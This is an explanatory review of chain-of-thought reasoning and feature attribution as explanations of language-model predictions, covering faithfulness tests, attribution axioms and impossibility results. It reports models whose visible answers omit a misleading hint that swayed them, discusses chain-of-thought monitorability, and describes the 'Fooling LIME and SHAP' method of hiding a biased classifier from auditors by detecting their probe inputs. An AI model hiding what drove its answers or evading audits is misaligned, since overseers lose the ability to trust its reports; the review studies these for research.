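# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning and Feature Attribution as Explanations of a Language Model's Predictions

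## Two ways to explain a model's prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. People now use these models to check facts, sort documents and support medical decisions, and many want to know what an answer is based on before they rely on it. One kind of explanation is written by the model itself, most often as a chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step text that comes before its final answer. The other is feature attribution, in which an outside method scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. Here, "prediction" means any output, from a one-word label to the solution of a problem.

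Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning and feature attribution both explain one output at a time. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, call this local explainability and separate it from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. A model computes each output through a very large number of arithmetic operations. A CoT or a set of attribution scores is a short, readable stand-in for that computation, and it can be wrong.

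### From prompt to answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text until the answer is finished. In each run, the text passes through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each layer updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens.

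Suppose the prompt asks for 17 + 25 and demands the number alone. The model then has only the computation behind the next token or two in which to find it. If it may write steps first, it can produce (10 + 20) + (7 + 5), then 30 + 12, then 42. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), which uses this sum, describes the change as one of what the model samples: a run of reasoning steps followed by an answer, where before there was an answer alone. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it in two parts, with x for the input, r for the reasoning and y for the answer:

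r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

The model samples a chain of thought given the input, then samples the answer given both, so the chain of thought becomes part of the prompt for the answer.

Researchers introduced the technique mainly to raise accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) did this by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. It also described the resulting text as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but noted in the same sentence that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long CoT before answering.

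There is a structural reason to take the text seriously. Within one run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out, a result that emerges in a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the CoT, which works as a kind of scratch memory. An experiment on GPT-4 supports the point. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) told the model to carry out the same steps as before but to print an asterisk in place of each step's result. The benefit of CoT vanished, so the model had been using the written results and not merely the extra computing time. (Other work cited there shows that models can learn to reason over empty filler tokens when someone trains them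 to, so the finding concerns GPT-4 as it was and is not a law.)

However, the argument applies only to tasks that need many steps in sequence. Korbak and colleagues observe that when a model could have answered at once, it may tend to reason in writing without needing to, and relevant computation can take place without appearing in the text. The formula also makes the answer depend on x as well as r, so something in the question can influence the answer directly. The written reasoning can therefore help cause an answer and still describe the other causes poorly.

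### Four things people call the explanation

"The model's explanation" may mean the raw CoT, a summary of it, a justification that the model writes after answering, or a list of the words that mattered to the prediction. Different processes produce these, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

Most users of commercial models never see the raw CoT, the text that the answer actually depends on. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, says that any visible reasoning text is a summary written by a different model, never the raw CoT, and that newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models and supplies a summary only on request, although the hidden tokens still take up room in the model's context and are billed to the customer. Google's *Gemini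 thinking* describes much the same arrangement. The practice goes back at least to OpenAI's o1 in 2024, when Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected to no longer being able to see how a model had handled a prompt. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the reasoning was competitive advantage.

A summary can look exactly like a CoT. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 and sees a few terse lines of Euclid's algorithm (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, and so on down to 21). These lines could pass for the model's own working, but a second model wrote them to summarise it. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this, and any errors the summariser makes add to any in the CoT itself. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the exception. OpenAI's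 *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open models send the raw text to a separate "analysis" channel. Outside researchers who want to study real CoTs therefore have good reason to work with open models.

The answer often contains some justification too, but this may not match the CoT, so someone who reads only the answer can miss a cause that the CoT states. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied cases where a misleading hint in the prompt had influenced an open-weight reasoning model's answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the CoT acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8%, neither did.

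A post-hoc self-explanation is the text a model generates when asked why it made a prediction. The explanation comes after the prediction, so it cannot have helped to produce that prediction. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are sceptical that such an explanation is introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as any other text, with no separate record of how it made the prediction.

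A list of important words can come from the model itself or from an attribution method. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) classifies such lists as self-explanations, alongside CoT and statements about what would have changed the answer, because a user can ask a model which words mattered. An attribution method calculates a list in the same format, so a reader may not be able to tell the two apart.

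### Explaining first or answering first

Systems that explain before answering and systems that answer before explaining both existed before CoT. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built both kinds for natural language inference, a task in which the system reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction, or neutral. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction, and a human annotator explained that holding a stick involves using one's hands. The researchers collected such explanations for all 570,000 pairs in an existing dataset and trained small neural networks on them.

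In predict-then-explain, called PredictAndExplain in the paper, the network chose a label and then generated an explanation for it. In explain-then-predict, one network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone.

| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, simple version | 81.59% | 49.8% |
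| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points and gave much better explanations, but the order was not the only difference. Camburu and colleagues tuned the predict-then-explain network for label accuracy and the others for the quality of their text. They graded explanations by hand on only the first hundred test items (for predict-then-explain, on the 80 of those it labeled correctly). They counted an explanation as correct if it gave a sound reason for the label, whether or not it described what the network had done.

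An advantage of the explain-then-predict design over CoT is that the second network receives only the explanation, so it must predict the label from that alone. CoT also produces the explanation first, but the model still has the question as input when it predicts the answer. Later definitions of explain-then-predict, including Sun's, allow this too, so a method with that name no longer necessarily predicts from the explanation alone.

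Even the strict design, which ties the label to the explanation, doesn't show where the explanation came from. The first network could in principle use a superficial cue to favour a label, then write an explanation to fit it. This dataset contains such cues. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" are frequent in contradictions, and a network that sees only the hypothesis gets about two thirds of the labels right. Camburu and colleagues found that the same shortcut mostly fails to produce good explanations. On the first hundred test items, a hypothesis-only network labelled 66 correctly, while a similar network scored only 6.83 for its explanations. This result was reassuring for the small networks of 2018, but it is probably less so for current models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any label.

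### The same prediction, explained twice

Feature attribution explains a finished prediction by estimating how much each part of the input influenced it. Some methods delete or mask words and record how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. LIME fits a simple substitute model around the one example, and SHAP averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. The result is usually a heat map of the input text, with the influential words in stronger colour. Because the model doesn't have to write an explanation, feature attribution works equally well on models that can't produce one. It does require many extra runs or access to the model's internals, and Herrewijnen and colleagues consider the amount of computation a real obstacle with the largest models. Scores for single words also miss the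 effects of words in combination. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" in a claim matters because the same name appears in the evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues use the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", which a model classifies as negative. The table shows a plausible CoT and a set of attribution scores for this review, both made up for illustration. A positive score means a push towards the label "negative".

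| | Explanation | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The reviewer calls the film boring, which is a complaint about the whole. "Visually ok" is faint praise for one aspect. The complaint weighs more, so the review is negative. | The model weighed a general complaint against faint praise, and this settled the label. |
| Feature attribution | boring 0.70, ok −0.20, all other words near zero | "Boring" pushed the output strongly towards "negative", and "ok" pushed it slightly the other way. |

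Every sentence of the CoT except its conclusion is literally about the film review. A reader who treats the CoT as a claim about the model is assuming that the model reached the label by these steps. The steps could be good reasons for the label and still have had no influence on it, for instance if the model labels anything containing "boring" as negative. The attribution scores are about the model itself, but they contain no reasons. They are compatible both with a model that understood the sentence and with one that matched a keyword, and a reader of the CoT hopes to learn which of these happened.

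A third form, also in Agarwal and colleagues, is the counterfactual. For example, the model would classify the review as positive if "great" replaced "boring". Anybody can check this by changing the word and running the model again. Many of the experiments on CoT and attribution in effect turn an explanation into a testable claim like this one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction most later work relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the prediction. They warn that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong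 about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

An explanation can help people without being faithful, so its helpfulness is not a test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

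Language models are especially prone to giving explanations that are convincing but don't accurately describe the model's own computation. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to training, in which models learn first from human writing and then from human raters who reward answers that read well. Both stages encourage explanations that people find convincing, without rewarding accuracy about the computation. Korbak and colleagues see reasoning models as a partial exception. When training rewards only the final answer, nothing directly pushes the CoT to look good, so it may contain things that the answer would not.

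Two further properties are distinct from these. Completeness is how many of the factors that influenced a prediction an explanation mentions. (Some work on attribution uses the word for the rule that scores add up to a fixed total, also known as efficiency.) An explanation can be accurate but leave out a factor, and Sun cites work arguing that a CoT that omits an influential cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if the omitted factor decided the answer, the reader gets a wrong idea of the model either way. A more complete explanation is also not always better. *Explanation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists minimality, which means naming only the few factors that were necessary, among the marks of a good explanation.

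Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared predictions made with and without explanations, and found that a model's own explanations improved them. These self-explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence against the view that a self-explanation is only a good guess that an outside observer could also make. However, a text can help an observer predict a model's outputs without describing how the model produced them.

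### Testing without a ground truth

Nobody can label a set of explanations as faithful or unfaithful to use as an answer key. The basic reason, which Jacovi and Goldberg give, is that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it is true would not need the explanation. Human-written explanations are not a substitute, because they record how a person would solve the task. A model may solve it differently or get it wrong, and an explanation of a wrong answer should describe how the model went wrong.

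The difficulty remains even with access to the model's parameters, because the computation consists of numbers and there is no agreed way to translate them into the concepts that explanations use. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot see even the numbers. Researchers have partly got around this by constructing tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps must have taken place. Sun notes that this "ground truth" applies only to those tasks.

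Every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy and needs an assumption that links what it measures to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests then in use, but did not endorse them. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third, which heat maps depend on, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

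Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for large language models. The same model can give different answers and explanations when given an identical prompt twice. A missing comma that no human reader would notice can change a prediction. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expressed one, because it relies on what it learned in training. Asking a model to explain itself changes the prompt, which sometimes changes the prediction. These are strong reasons to distrust a single run of a single test, but testing can still be useful because an experimenter can repeat runs and measure how much irrelevant edits alone change the output.

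Most of the research uses five proxies. The oldest is to delete words. If an attribution method ranks a word as important, removing it should change the prediction, and keeping only the top-ranked words should preserve it. However, text with words missing is unlike anything the model normally receives. The second is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, check that it changes the model's answer, and see whether the explanation mentions it. This comes closest to testing an explanation against a known truth, but it covers only the planted cause. The third is to edit the reasoning by cutting a CoT short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the text probably mattered little. The fourth is to trace how inputs or internal activity influence the answer and the explanation, then compare the two, which works only as well as researchers can identify the relevant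 signals. The fifth is simulatability, which tests whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour.

Sun tested whether several measures of CoT faithfulness agree by training models to score well on one measure and then applying the rest. Improving on one measure often did not improve scores on the others, even among measures that all work by editing the reasoning. Sun concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should report them together. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. They argued that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails.

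## How attribution scores are computed and what they guarantee

Attribution methods differ in how they alter an input and how they turn the resulting changes in output into one score per word. These choices can flip the sign of a score, so a reader needs to know which method produced a heat map before drawing conclusions from it.

Take a sentiment model that outputs the probability that a review is positive, and suppose a user wants to explain its output for "not bad". There are four ways to keep or delete the two words:

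| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| not bad | 0.7 |

Each word alone lowers the output, but together they raise it.

### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, the simplest method, deletes one word at a time and records how far the output falls. With f for the model, x for the text and x∖i for the text without word i:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x∖i)

Deleting "not" leaves "bad", so "not" scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Deleting "bad" leaves "not", so "bad" scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Each score correctly measures the effect of one deletion. However, the scores add up to 0.9, while the output for the phrase is only 0.2 higher than for an empty text. The words raise the output only in combination, and occlusion includes the whole combined effect in both scores. The scores also don't show that "bad" alone lowers the output by 0.4. Redundant words cause the opposite problem. If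 a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either is enough for a negative label, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed deleting many random combinations of words instead. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), runs the model on each shortened text and fits a linear model g to the outputs. This linear model has one coefficient per word, and the coefficients are the scores. LIME looks for the g that minimises

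Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the sampled texts z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original text grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω(g) penalises complexity. For text, it caps the number of words with non-zero scores.

In the example, suppose LIME samples each of the four texts once, with weights of 1 for the full phrase, ½ for each single word and ¼ for the empty text. The best fit gives "not" a score of 0.37 and "bad" a score of 0.07. With equal weights, the scores are 0.25 and −0.05. Whether "bad" appears as evidence for or against a positive label therefore depends on the weights, which most readers of a heat map never see.

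LIME can still be useful for finding faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. The top words in a LIME explanation included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, however, that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully.

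### Shapley values and integrated gradients

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Here the participants are words. Imagine adding them to an empty text one at a time and noting how much each changes the output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With n words in the set N, and v(S) for the output when only the words in S are present:

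φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Adding "not" first changes the output from 0.5 to 0.4 (−0.1), and adding it after "bad" changes the output from 0.1 to 0.7 (+0.6), for an average change of 0.25. The changes for "bad" are −0.4 and +0.3, which average −0.05. The two averages sum to 0.2, the difference between the output for the full phrase (0.7) and the output for the empty text (0.5).

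Shapley values divide up this gap and do not predict the effect of an edit. Deleting "bad" lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4, although someone who sees its score of −0.05 might expect a slight rise. Neither occlusion nor SHAP shows that "not" reverses the effect of "bad", which is what a person would most want to know here. If the words acted separately, the output for "not bad" would be 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0. It is 0.7, so the combination adds 0.7. Occlusion counts this amount twice and SHAP gives half to each word, but a list of single-word scores cannot show it separately.

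Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation because a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so practical versions use a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, and their Kernel SHAP method estimates them this way. Shapley values also require a definition of a "missing" feature. In principle, SHAP averages over the values that the missing features could take given the known ones. Common implementations draw those values independently, which can create combinations that never occur.

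Integrated gradients deletes nothing but needs access to the model's gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to fix a flaw in plain gradients. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Integrated gradients therefore moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

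IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Using 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral to within 5%. For text, the method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The recommended baseline sets all these numbers to zero, which does not correspond to any real text.

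### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data. The usual Shapley axioms are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
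- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four. Occlusion satisfies all but efficiency. Lundberg and Lee reach the same uniqueness result using a property they call consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME with its usual weights can violate efficiency, consistency or both.

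Shapley values are unique only among methods that treat each feature as either present or absent. Integrated gradients also satisfies versions of the four axioms, but it uses inputs between the baseline and the real one, so its results can differ. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

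The axioms also include implementation invariance, which requires that two models with identical outputs on every input receive identical scores. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain outputs. But it also means that the scores cannot distinguish between two models that reach the same outputs by different reasoning, so scores can satisfy the axioms without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

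### The impossibility theorems

People often use a score to infer what would happen if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The paper proves that no method that satisfies efficiency and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can guarantee in general that such inferences are correct.

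In their set-up, a user has two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near one input. For instance, the output may rise as a feature increases, or it may fall. The user must choose between them from the attribution scores alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, in each case for the least favourable model. For every possible decision rule, the theorem says:

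specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and already reaches this limit. No rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a better result.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and the usual methods give correct answers for linear models.

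The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. In a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, linearity means that a feature's score depends only on its own effect. By efficiency, that score must equal the effect at the feature's actual value minus the average effect over the baseline. The average depends on how the model behaves far from the input, so one can choose any behaviour near the input and then change the function elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. A feature can therefore have the same score in a model that rises near the input and in one that falls.

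The theorem does not directly cover words that are merely present or absent, but the same thing can happen with them. The second model below is made up so that its Shapley values match those of the first.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Output for empty text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output for "not" | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Output for "bad" | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Output for "not bad" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of "not" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
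| Shapley value of "bad" | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Change if someone deletes "bad" | −0.3 | +0.05 |

A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. None of the datasets was text, so how often these methods fail this way on language models is still unknown.

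Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. To test whether an output depends on a feature, one can vary the feature at random and check whether the output changes. In their example, the output changes no faster than the inputs, and the user wants to detect output changes above 1% when ten features vary by 5%. With about 20,000 queries, the user can detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, five queries are enough for a single feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

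For text, occlusion is already a direct query of this kind. It measures only the effect of deleting a particular word from a particular text, but it measures that correctly. When a question is harder to answer by querying the model directly, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, suggest training a separate model to answer it from the explanation. If that model does badly, the explanation probably lacks the information a person would need.

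### Heat maps that survive a change of model

A more basic requirement is that the scores depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned parameters with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise its examples, and compared their heat maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

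Plain gradients changed substantially as layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same heat maps however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, but the correlation between the original and new scores, with signs included, fell to zero almost immediately. The outline stayed because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images very similar to some of the heat maps. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

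Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected in *A Note about* that an earlier version of this study ignored the signs of the scores and counted black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black, and with a black baseline these pixels score zero for any network, which makes two heat maps look alike. On the remaining pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 without signs, roughly what multiplying the image by random numbers would give, and to zero with signs. They cautioned that this did not prove the method trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at the pictures and not at the numbers.

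Later work questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task is designed to control for this. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly beat integrated gradients. Some similarity between heat maps before and after randomization is also legitimate. If the lower layers, which have not been randomized, do not respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful heat map should leave the lake blank both times.

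The check is therefore useful for catching a method whose scores don't depend on the model, but not for ranking methods. For text too, the plausibility of a heat map is poor evidence that it is faithful, so some researchers plant a known shortcut in a model and test whether the shortcut gets high scores.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can largely control the explanations. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and a regulator who may query it. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs, and these often look nothing like real data. The company can therefore train a detector to recognise them and build a classifier e from two others:

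e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased classifier and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get the biased decision, while the explanation mostly describes ψ.

They tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in US communities, and German loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race or, for the loans, only gender. When ψ used a single innocuous feature, LIME ranked that feature first in 100% of cases on the first two datasets and 91% on the third. The attack on SHAP displaced race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases. When ψ used two features, that share fell to 67% and 71% on the first two datasets. Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's resistance to efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to the real difference, which tends to spread them over several features. In the attack on SHAP, the disguised classifier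 also agreed with the biased one on only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% in the attack on LIME.

Defenders of the methods blame the sampling. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) notes that SHAP may generate samples that are easy to spot, such as a large house with a small price, and proposes generating realistic ones. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) also attributes LIME's weakness to sampling. In the original experiment, race returned to the top of the rankings when the detector could not tell real data from altered data, which supports this view. But realistic samples are hard to produce. According to *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), one defence needs constraints that experts write by hand. Researchers were still proposing new defences in 2025, including *SHLIME*.

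This weakness also affects models that aren't designed to mislead, because their scores still depend on how they handle inputs they would never normally receive, such as the single word "not" submitted as a film review. The experiment used only tables, but a similar attack on a language model seems feasible because text with missing words should also be easy to detect.

### When the output is a long text

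All of these methods explain a single number, such as the probability of a label. A long answer has no such number, so the user has to choose one. An obvious choice is the probability of each output token. Sundararajan and colleagues used this for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, and found that "Morgen" depended mostly on "morning" and "und" mostly on "and". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps per attribution because the network was highly non-linear.

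This works well for a five-word sentence, but the number of scores grows quickly. A 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer give 500,000 scores, plus almost 500,000 more because each output token also depends on the ones before it. One way to reduce the number is to explain the log probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. SHAP and integrated gradients are linear in the output they explain, so an input token's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for each output token. However, this total measures how much the input token favoured the exact wording of the answer. An edit to the prompt might make that wording much less likely while the model still gives the same answer in other words.

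The alternative is to let the model write a new answer after each edit and measure how much the meaning has changed. This requires a measure of similarity, and an answer may change merely because sampling is random. It is also slow. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) used only 100 test items per dataset because LIME took so much computation, even though its models only had to choose a label and had at most 304 million parameters. Some methods, such as MExGen, reduce the computation by scoring whole sentences or phrases before single words.

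When a model writes a CoT, its answer depends on both the question and the CoT, so the user must also choose whether to keep the CoT fixed while deleting words from the question. If the CoT stays fixed, the scores measure only the direct influence of those words. A misleading hint that changed the answer only by changing the CoT could then score close to zero. If the model writes a new CoT after each deletion, the scores include this indirect influence, but the user needs many runs to distinguish it from random variation.

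## Words the model names against words attribution finds

Self-explanations are easiest to compare with attributions when both have the same format, and researchers have mostly used the format of attributions. They ask the model which input words mattered to its prediction, or ask it to score every word, then compare its response with an attribution method's results. The model's response is a self-explanation but not a full CoT, because it has no steps and does not show how the words combined to produce the answer. A model that is bad at listing the words that mattered might still write a faithful CoT, so the results below apply to CoT only indirectly.

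### Scoring a list of words

The usual tests delete words and run the model again. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the experimenter deletes the listed words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the experimenter keeps those words and deletes everything else. With f for the model, x for the text and k for the number of words on the list:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

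sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top k words alone)

A good list has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. A third measure, the decision-flip rate, is the share of texts in which deleting the listed words changes the predicted label.

In the earlier example, the output was 0.7 for "not bad", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.4 for "not". A list that names only "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.3. A list that names only "bad" has a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of 0.6, so "not" scores better on both measures. The decision-flip rate does not distinguish between the two lists, because deleting either word takes the output below 0.5 and turns the label negative.

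With longer texts, the result also depends on how many words are counted as top words. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes the common solution of repeating the deletion at several cut-offs and averaging the results.

### ChatGPT on a hundred film reviews

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, made the first careful comparison of this kind. They took 100 random sentences from a well-known collection of film reviews and asked ChatGPT to label each one positive or negative, give its confidence from 0 to 1, and score every word and punctuation mark from −1 to 1. One prompt asked for the scores first (explain-then-predict) and the other for the label first (predict-then-explain). They then calculated occlusion and LIME scores under each prompt. They treated ChatGPT under each prompt as a separate model because the prompts differed.

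Huang and colleagues could not use integrated gradients because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to ChatGPT's gradients. They also had no access to its probabilities, so they used the confidence score that ChatGPT generated as text for the output f(x). Even the occlusion and LIME scores in this study therefore depend on the model's self-reported confidence.

| Order and method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Labels flipped by deleting the top word |
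|---|---|---|---|
| Explain first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Explain first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Explain first: ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Predict first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Predict first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Predict first: ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

No method was clearly best. With only 100 reviews, the difference between flipping 10% and 7% of labels is three reviews.

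ChatGPT's own scores needed far fewer queries than LIME's. LIME's standard software would have sent 5,000 queries for each review, and even after Huang and colleagues reduced this to an average of 183, an explanation took about 20 minutes. ChatGPT produced its scores in the same reply as the label, but asking for them lowered its accuracy. It labelled 92% of the reviews correctly when it had nothing to explain, 88% when it scored the words afterwards and 85% when it scored them first. When the prompt asked only for a few important words, accuracy fell further, to 83% and 80%. Writing a CoT first usually helps with mathematics, but Huang and colleagues suspect that word scores represent the reasoning behind a sentiment label poorly, so a model that has to rely on them does worse.

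Huang and colleagues found high disagreement between every pair of methods, even though the methods' lists did equally well on these tests. They suggest that the tests may be too weak to tell good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods are mediocre and a much better explanation exists. The equal scores therefore may not be enough reason to replace LIME's list with the model's own, even though the model's list takes almost no extra computation.

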